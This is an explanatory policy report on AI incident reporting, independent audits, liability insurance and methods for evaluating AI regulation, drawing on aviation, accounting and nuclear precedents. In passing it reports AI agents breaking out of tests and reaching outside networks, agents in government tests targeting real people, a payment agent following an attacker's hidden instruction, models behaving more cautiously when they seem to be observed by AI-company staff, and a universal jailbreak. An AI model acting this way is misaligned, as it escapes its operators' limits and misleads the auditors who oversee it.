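Lawyers disagree about which AI incidents must be reported under EU law. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta say the Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the breach, but that future incidents may not be covered. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

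This uncertainty has practical effects. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their summer break-ins insufficient and has sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. These requests could produce much more information than the companies chose to publish, but the AI Office also enforces the rules, which makes it closer to the FAA than to the NTSB.

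### The new federal process

The White House's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, held its first formal meeting on 15 October 2026. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The task force's 120-day clock runs until mid-February 2027, and by mid-November Michael said there had been progress on national reporting standards.

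A day after the meeting, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator had set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, so it could cover both the visa applications and a break-out that never left the developer's network. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

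The guidance asks developers to limit what agents can access, watch for unexpected activity, and be able to shut agents down quickly. After an incident, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the underlying cause, and strengthen their controls before the agent resumes work. They should also tell affected parties and the government, and share information publicly.

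This is the broadest definition in the table, but it excludes cases where an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instruction, because the guidance counts that agent as "instructed". The invented bank's payment agent could therefore send £80,000 to a fraudster without causing a control incident. The agencies drew this distinction because an agent that crosses a boundary unprompted has a different fault from one that a criminal has deceived. But a reporting system that covered only control incidents would miss much of the harm that AI agents could cause.

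The practices are voluntary and the task force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). But the Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers if AI companies don't cooperate, The Information reports in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

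The official designing the federal AI reporting system has threatened companies with penalties, which may produce more reports but probably less candid ones. Pilots came to trust a reporting scheme run by NASA because NASA could not punish them. Wei and Heim, who examined nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discuss how schemes run by regulators differ from those run by agencies with no regulatory role. The federal AI system could follow aviation by having companies report near misses to an agency that cannot penalise them.

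### GovAI's proposals

In GovAI's brief, Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations that would bring AI much closer to aviation's system. Two would widen the reporting duty to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would close the gap the Hugging Face breach exposed. It could also help companies learn from one another's mistakes, as TWA could have learned from United's. Several developers connected agents to the real internet during tests in 2026, and an early warning from one might have led the others to check their own tests.

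To give investigators better evidence, GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve, much as regulators require aircraft to carry flight recorders. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its operator. An aircraft has a registration number, but an organisation that finds an agent in its network may not know who operates it.

GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. METR could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI allowed it to, and another developer might refuse.

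The brief does not settle who should do this work. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent AI investigation agency and a channel for the public to report incidents. The Philadelphia police could have used such a channel if they had known that an AI model had sent the tip.

Government testers would be poorly suited to investigate every incident, because an agency should not be the only investigator of its own mistakes. In July 2026, for example, agents in one of AISI's tests targeted real people and organisations. The NTSB's independence from the FAA guards against the same conflict of interest in aviation.

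An AI investigator would also need to work faster than the NTSB usually does. A final report after a year might describe a model its developer had already replaced. Aviation investigators typically publish a preliminary report after about 30 days, which seems a better target for AI. OpenAI's apology to Australia supports this, since the company regretted holding back its preliminary findings.

GovAI also proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. After an investigation, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and somebody would check that they had fixed it and that the rest of the industry had learned from it. These checks could prevent a stalemate like the one over the Washington collision, at least for fixes within a developer's control.

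The case for these proposals is reasonably strong, although no government has tested the whole package on AI. The evidence is strongest for wider reporting duties and preserved records, because existing laws missed known incidents and nobody can investigate without data. The evidence for safe harbours is weaker. Pilots, whose livelihoods depend on their licences, responded well to protection from punishment, but AI developers may worry more about lawsuits and their share price, which protection from a regulator would not affect.

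### Would companies report against themselves?

Lawyers already warn companies about written records of product dangers, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could learn from a candid incident report what engineers knew and when. Under its December 2026 guidance, the Justice Department expects companies to detect AI problems quickly, fix them, and be ready to explain themselves to prosecutors (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A company could reasonably worry that its report would show it had fallen short of those expectations.

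The risk of prosecution for a computer break-in currently seems limited. The main US computer crime law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta note that it is hard to identify such a person when an AI agent acts on its own. Civil lawsuits may be the greater concern.

Aviation has a partial solution. US law bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can still use the facts investigators collected. A similar AI rule could protect an investigator's conclusions and a company's early report without stopping victims from suing over the same event. It should probably exclude deliberate violations, as the pilots' scheme does, so that a company couldn't escape punishment for them by confessing.

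The White House task force has recommended a different kind of protection, in which federal agencies would give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily report cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The proposal concerns companies affected by AI-driven attacks, so it would more clearly help a victim such as Hugging Face than a developer such as OpenAI.

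### Secrets and trivial reports

Incident reports can also contain trade secrets or help attackers. An exact account of how an agent escaped from a test could show criminals which weaknesses to look for. This is a good reason to delay publishing technical details until the affected companies have repaired their systems, but not to keep the whole event secret. The investigator could receive all the evidence, while other developers get the lessons they need and the public learns what happened and who was affected.

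Developers accept part of this argument. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for notifying the right people promptly. But the US law that protects companies when they exchange information about threats, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is due to expire in December 2026. The Next Web warns that without it, companies' lawyers could block such exchanges.

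Requiring companies to report near misses could also overwhelm investigators with trivial cases. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tests a month, and in one of every 10,000 a barrier stops the agent from doing something unauthorised. That developer would report 100 near misses a month. But if 80 of them came from the same faulty network setting, investigators would need to examine that fault only once.

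NASA's scheme has received more than two million reports since 1976. Its analysts look for patterns rather than investigating each report, and they warn the FAA and airlines about the most urgent hazards. AI authorities could do the same, and the federal guidance already asks developers to score incidents and near misses by severity. A law could require a separate report each time an agent reached an outside system, but only monthly totals for attempts that a barrier stopped. It could also require developers to state how many tests they ran, so that authorities could compare rates as well as totals.

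## Can outside audits and insurance keep AI developers in check?

Outside audits can show whether an AI developer keeps its safety promises if someone else sets the standard and checks the auditor. Insurance gives companies a reason to prevent frequent, measurable losses. It does much less to prevent catastrophes, which could cost more than any insurer or developer could pay.

### How a financial audit works

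A company's managers prepare its accounts, so investors need more than the managers' word that the accounts are accurate. Large US companies start with internal controls, which are procedures that prevent errors and theft, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. The company's internal auditors test whether staff follow these procedures. An outside accounting firm then tests the controls again, checks a sample of transactions, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. A committee of independent directors hires that firm and hears any complaints it has about the managers.

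The system also depends on bodies outside the company. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules, so that two auditors will judge the same profits in much the same way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both boards and can take companies to court.

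Fair accounts don't mean a business is safe. Ernst & Young approved Lehman Brothers' accounts less than a year before the bank collapsed in 2008.

### What Enron's collapse showed

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by about $586 million, and it went bankrupt the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it risked losing $52 million a year if it upset Enron's managers.

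When Enron went bankrupt, the accounting profession largely policed itself. The big firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte's review, published a month after the bankruptcy, gave Andersen a clean result.

We can't tell from Enron alone whether the consulting fees caused the failure, because Andersen also wanted to keep the audit. Studies of other companies reached conflicting conclusions about whether auditors with large consulting fees were more lenient. Clearer evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the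 factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the change in how auditors were paid.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let US companies pay their auditors, but it barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It had the board's audit committee choose the auditor instead of the managers, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Chief executives must now certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Under Section 404, managers must assess their company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must check those controls as well.

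### Did the reform improve accounts?

The number of companies correcting their past accounts rose after the Act, peaked in 2006 and then fell. This trend is hard to interpret because the early rise may only mean that auditors were looking harder.

Companies with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares could delay complying with Section 404, so the economist Peter Iliev ran a better test by comparing companies on either side of that threshold. In a 2010 article, he reported that companies that had to comply stated their profits more cautiously, but that complying reduced the market value of small companies. This is fairly good evidence that the rule changed accounts and that its costs outweighed its benefits for small firms, but it is weak evidence about companies the size of Enron.

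A 2009 SEC study estimated that Section 404 cost companies subject to the outside check an average of $2.9 million a year before regulators simplified the rules in 2007, and $2.3 million afterward. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted smaller companies from that check. For an AI developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $2.3 million would be less than half a percent of revenue, but nobody yet knows what a thorough audit of a frontier developer would cost.

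Auditors still make many mistakes. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. It selects many audits because they are riskier, so the overall rate is probably lower, but without inspections the public would not know about these failures.

### The White House accord beside a financial audit

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026 has four layers, which Mascellino describes. It follows the structure of a financial audit quite closely inside the company but lacks most of the outside bodies that a financial audit involves.

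| Part of a financial audit | What the accord has |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems |
| Internal auditors | A team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find |
| Outside auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls |
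| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from all of these teams |
| Common standards | None yet; the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop them |
| Inspection of auditors | None |
| Enforcement | None; President Trump called the accord "morally binding" |

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce the commitments. The accord allows for the possibility that governments might eventually turn them into law.

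The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| What each company should have | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over model safety | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
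| Its own minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | January 2027 |

No date is set for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had tested any controls. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the companies have to set the standards, and each company will set its own. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

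The accord also leaves open who may be an auditor, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or limit the audit to minor risks and let customers assume it had covered everything.

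Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI audits. So does A-LIGN, whose Patrick Sullivan makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both firms could gain from rules that kept out cheaper or less qualified competitors. They are still right that the accord has no rules for auditors, but their remedies deserve more caution. Accreditation designed around established audit firms could exclude small non-profit groups such as METR, which may know much more about how models behave. Desai accepts that auditors need both kinds of expertise and that the process must be affordable for smaller developers.

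### Illinois's audit duty from 2028

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both parties supported the bill, which passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The law has several of the rules that the accord lacks. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the auditor must have proven expertise in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Other provisions are meant to keep the auditor independent and give it all the material it needs, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish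 a redacted version. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue, and the share would be far smaller for the largest companies, so bad publicity may be a greater threat than the fine.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the auditor's main task is to check whether the company follows its own published safety framework. A company that promised little could therefore pass easily, while one with an ambitious framework might fail.

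Lawyers also disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, describe it as covering all of the Act's obligations. DLA Piper reads it as covering only the section on safety frameworks, in which case an auditor would not have to examine whether the developer reported incidents on time.

In Illinois, the developer decides what to redact, for reasons that include trade secrets and security, and sends state officials the same redacted version. DLA Piper finds nothing in the law that explicitly entitles officials to see the full report. By contrast, the SEC can demand an auditor's working papers. Illinois officials could judge the redactions better if they could see the redacted text.

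Other governments are considering similar rules. A draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license audit organisations, and Virginia has told officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

### Who should write the standard?

The law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks an independent board should set the requirements and auditors should check whether developers meet them. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that the president would control a federal AI regulator, since a June 2026 Supreme Court decision made every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. A private board would be harder for a president to direct.

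The model comes from accounting, where the profession set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. For about 25 years the committee was, in Gadinis's word, a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full-time, had given up their ties to firms, and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

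This history supports the case for an independent board, but it is weaker evidence that governments don't need to intervene. The club reformed because a powerful regulator refused to accept its work. AI developers are writing their own standards under the accord, and no US agency can put the same pressure on them.

Accountants also had an easier subject. They argue about when to count a sale as income, but they have centuries of practice in measuring profit. An AI board would have to define an adequate safeguard while researchers still disagree about which tests are informative. It could begin with requirements that auditors can already check, such as how quickly a company must detect an unauthorised action and which records it must keep.

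In September 2026 California's Governor Newsom signed two laws on checking AI systems, CIO Dive reported. One creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and the other covers organisations that verify AI systems. The second law, which its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes as voluntary, takes effect on 1 January. A legislative committee called these organisations "super-auditors" because they would assess whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. Neither law sets the common standard that Gadinis wants auditors to use.

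### Can anyone audit a frontier model?

Few people are qualified to audit AI developers. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Otherwise nobody can check that role's work. He also thinks a million documents would be useless to auditors who can't question the staff. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the field has about a year and a half to train people before Illinois's third-party oversight begins.

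In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the company's own risk teams. This would give evaluators more access but could make them less independent. Chiodo expects evaluators to befriend the staff and then find it harder to criticise them. Anthropic would let evaluators publish their findings but keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary information. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards doubts that this would settle the matter, because decisions about redaction would be political and commercial.

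More than 100 researchers and other specialists set out conditions for such work in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). AI companies should not own the evaluators, give them other significant business, or make their pay depend on what they find. Companies should also use several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. These conditions would have ruled out Andersen's consulting work for Enron. They would still let a developer choose and pay its evaluator, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

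A model's behaviour can also mislead an auditor. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. The average effects were small, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for AI companies. The written reasoning of some older models showed that they had identified the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it can't detect them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of past conversations can't reveal new problems before they occur.

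The shortage is less serious for some kinds of audit. Ordinary security auditors could check whether a developer's alarms work, whether its test machines can reach the internet, and whether managers acted on earlier warnings. Judging whether a model is dangerous takes specialists, but even a few can find serious faults. Gadinis notes that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request.

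### How the nuclear industry shares the cost of an accident

An audit can expose a weak safeguard, but the developer may still decide that fixing it costs too much. Liability insurance, which pays the people a company harms, could change that decision if riskier companies had to pay higher premiums.

Nuclear power has the best-known scheme for insuring a very large accident. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more protection. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced the government's share with a fund paid for by the industry.

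The scheme now has two layers. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large US reactor must pay up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is:

$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The owners pay only after an accident, in yearly instalments, so they don't have to keep a large fund in reserve. Liability is capped at the total, and Congress would decide whether to provide more if damages exceeded it. Victims of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island received about $71 million, well within the first layer. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost several times the American total.

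The second layer gives each owner a reason to care about its rivals' safety. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. They had other reasons too, including fear of stricter regulation, so the fund explains at most part of their decision.

The cap has the opposite effect, because owners don't pay for harm above it. It also acts as a subsidy, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

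In 2024 the researcher Cristian Trout proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if they had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance. A shared fund would be harder to build because there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Six companies would each have to promise about $2.6 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer. A disaster serious enough to need the money might also ruin the value of all six companies at once.

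### When do insurers make companies safer?

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Insurers counteract this by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began doing this in 1866, when boiler explosions were common and engineers could find defects such as cracked plates by looking.

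The bank with the payment agent is a customer of this kind. It loses an average of £160,000 a year to forged invoices, so an insurer might charge £200,000 a year to cover those losses. If a check costing £50,000 a year halved the losses, the premium could fall to £100,000, and the bank would save £50,000 a year overall. An insurer with many such customers would also learn from their claims which safeguards work.

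Insurers need enough claims to learn from if premiums are to reflect a customer's precautions. For rare events there may be almost none, and the premium will reflect guesswork more than precautions. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz also argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to prevent losses, partly because competitors can copy whatever an insurer learns about safety.

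Correlated losses cause a different problem. Suppose an insurer has £50 million available for claims and covers 50 banks, each with a one-in-50 chance every year of losing £10 million to an AI failure. The average cost is £10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed the £50 million about once in 2,000 years. But if all 50 banks use the same model and one hidden instruction can make it fail at every bank, they may all lose £10 million in the same year. The average cost is the same, but the insurer will owe £500 million once in 50 years and be able to pay only a tenth of it.

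Some losses are too large for insurance to keep developers in check. For example, a developer worth $10 billion might have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm to the public would be $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its average loss would be $10 million a year. It would lose money by spending $100 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the public would gain ten times that amount. A $1 billion insurance policy would hardly change this calculation, since the insurer would expect to pay only $1 million a year, so governments need direct safety rules for such dangers.

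### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have been willing to cover narrow AI failures. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, that pay when a chatbot or other AI tool makes costly errors. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard that customers must meet. By November 2026 it had joined with the main US accountants' body to offer a combined audit and certification. Desai reports that this includes new tests of the agents every quarter. This approach is close to the boiler insurer's method, and quarterly tests suit products that change often.

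Insurers have been more wary of open-ended liability. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a shop's insurer adopts them, the shop's general policy might no longer cover a claim that its chatbot defamed a customer.

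Frontier developers can buy relatively little insurance. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one developer's mistake.

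Courts have also yet to decide who pays when an AI agent acts on its own. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs reject the agent's autonomy as a defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering documents about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Until courts or legislators settle this, an insurer can't tell whether a developer, its customer or neither would be liable, so it has good reason to charge a high price or exclude the risk.

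## How can the effect of a government measure on AI be measured?

An evaluator can measure a rule's effect by comparing what happened under it with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). This works best for frequent harms that somebody records consistently, such as payment fraud. It hardly works for rare catastrophes, so evaluators have to measure the safeguards against them instead.

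### Enforcement, compliance, behaviour and harm

Suppose a financial regulator caps the payments that AI agents, like the one at the invented bank, can make to new recipients. An evaluation could measure success at four levels:

| Level | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Does the regulator check banks and penalise violations? | Inspections and fines |
| Compliance | Have banks installed the cap? | Audits of the agents' settings |
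| Behaviour | Do agents send less money to new recipients? | Payment records |
| Harm | Do customers lose less money to fraud? | Fraud losses from all kinds of payment |

Success at one level does not show success at the next. A bank might pay its fines and carry on without a cap. Every bank might install the cap, but their agents could still send the same total in smaller payments. Agents might send much less money to new recipients, but total losses could stay the same if fraudsters switch to tricking the banks' human staff.

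A low figure can also be ambiguous. If the regulator issues no fines, it may be doing nothing, or every bank may be obeying the rule.

### Forecasting the costs of the EU AI Act

Governments often estimate a rule's effects before they adopt it. In its 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, the European Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI systems. It chose mandatory rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

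The cost figures came from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They estimated how many hours of work each requirement would take and multiplied the hours by a typical wage. For an average AI system, which they assumed would cost €170,000 to develop, the results were:

| Requirement | Maximum cost per system |
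|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| All five | €29,277 (17% of the development cost) |

The Commission counted only the first three towards the developer's costs. It reasoned that competent developers already test for accuracy, and that users would pay for human oversight. It then subtracted about a third for other work companies would do anyway, which left €6,000–7,000 per system. The Commission called this 4–5% of the development cost, although its own figures give 3.5–4.1%.

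It applied the 4–5% to the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion, and assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. The result was €100–500 million, plus about €100 million for checking compliance.

The Center for Data Innovation (2021) published a far higher estimate of €31 billion over five years. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the think tank that led the support study, suggests that the center multiplied all AI investment by 17%. The highest investment forecasts for 2021–2025 total €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion, which matches the center's estimate.

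CEPS objected that the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and that few companies would have to start from nothing. If 10% of systems are high-risk, the same calculation gives €3.1 billion. Also replacing the 17% with the Commission's 4–5% lowers the result to €0.7–0.9 billion, so the two assumptions together change the estimate by a factor of about 40.

CEPS was right that the center should not have applied the cost to all AI. But the share of systems that would count as high-risk was a guess, because legislators had not yet settled the list. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Benjamin Mueller, who wrote the center's report, said the debate depended on this share.

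They also disagreed about quality management systems, a company's internal procedures for controlling how it develops a product. CEPS estimated that a new system would cost €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The Commission left this out because most of the companies affected already had one. Leaving it out is reasonable for an established manufacturer, but a start-up without a system could face a bill many times higher than €7,000. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, point out that the Commission excluded some costs that its support study had counted, so the two are best treated as separate sources.

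Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, criticised the assessment for ignoring indirect costs, such as small firms deciding not to invest in AI. These costs could be large, but they are as hard to observe as drugs that companies never develop.

### Why the benefits had no price

The Commission described the AI Act's benefits to safety and fundamental rights in words and graded each option with up to three plus signs. It gave no monetary figure for these benefits.

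Putting a monetary value on the rules' benefits would have required knowing how many people AI systems were harming, what share of that harm the rules would prevent, and how much each prevented harm was worth. In 2021, nobody had a reliable count of the harm, and the share prevented would have been a guess. Valuing each prevented harm would have meant putting a price on rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Costs are easier to estimate because companies can list the work they would have to do.

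The Commission could still have calculated how large the benefits needed to be. Suppose that preventing one harm, such as an AI system wrongly rejecting a job applicant, is worth €10,000. The rules would then have to prevent 20,000–60,000 such harms a year to justify €200–600 million in costs. Critics and supporters could then argue about whether that number is plausible, although the calculation alone does not show whether the rules are worthwhile.

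### Later reviews and simulations

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to report on how well supervision works by 2 August 2028 and on the whole law by 2 August 2029, and to repeat each report every four years. The Commission must also check every year whether the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses need changing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has already amended the Act, so evaluators will have to specify which version they are assessing.

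The European Commission's impact assessment for the EU AI Act proposed counting serious incidents, both in total and as a share of the AI systems in use, and treating a lower number as a success. But the Act creates the duty to report these incidents, so there will be no comparable figures from before it. The Commission's 2020 baseline survey measured how many companies used AI, not how much harm AI caused.

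When data are missing, some researchers use simulations. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, the media and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the organisations' decisions. Keeping test questions secret brought most test scores closer to customers' satisfaction, but moved a few further away. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor", and say that checking such simulations against reality is an open problem.

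*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used an algorithm to choose among policy options. The algorithm chose only a few cheap and highly rated options when cost, public participation and harm reduction had equal weight, but many more when harm reduction had priority. Such a simulation can show how a recommendation depends on the user's priorities, but it is not evidence that a real policy worked.

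### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison. If fraud losses fall after a payment cap takes effect, the evaluator attributes the fall to the cap. But losses may also have fallen because banks bought better filters or a new model was harder to trick. AI changes so quickly that there is nearly always another possible explanation.

Timing can also mislead, because regulators often act after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. In his 2012 testimony to the US Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the business professor David Levine explained that workplace injuries usually fall after a sudden rise. An inspector who visits after a serious accident may therefore seem to have made the workplace safer.

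Difference-in-differences removes some of these errors by using a comparison group. Suppose one country adopts the payment cap and a similar country does not. The table shows harmful incidents per 1,000 AI agents:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Country without it | 11 | 10 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 incidents per 1,000 agents. A before-and-after comparison would have given −3.

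This estimate depends on the "parallel trends" assumption that, without the rule, harm in the first country would also have fallen by one, from 12 to 11. The two countries don't have to start with the same level of harm. But if banks in the first country also installed better fraud filters that year, the estimate of the rule's effect would include the effect of the filters.

The rule might also affect the comparison country, because a developer may find it cheaper to add the same safeguard to its agents everywhere. If this caused half of the second country's improvement, the underlying trend was only −0.5, and the rule's true effect in the first country was −2.5.

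*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plans an evaluation of a new Indian data law. It warns that the law is taking effect just as companies adopt generative AI, and recommends comparing India with countries that received the technology without the law.

An event study estimates the difference between the groups in each period before and after the rule. In the example, the first country starts with one more incident per 1,000 agents than the second and ends with one fewer. If the gap stayed at one for several years and fell only after the rule, the rule is a plausible cause. If it had already shrunk from three to two to one before the rule, much of the later change might have happened anyway. A steady gap beforehand makes the assumption more credible but can't prove it, because something else could have changed at the same time as the rule.

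*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used both methods on 279,131 petitions. It compared countries where the platform had introduced an AI tool with Australia, where earlier trends had been similar. It found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but not what the petitions achieved.

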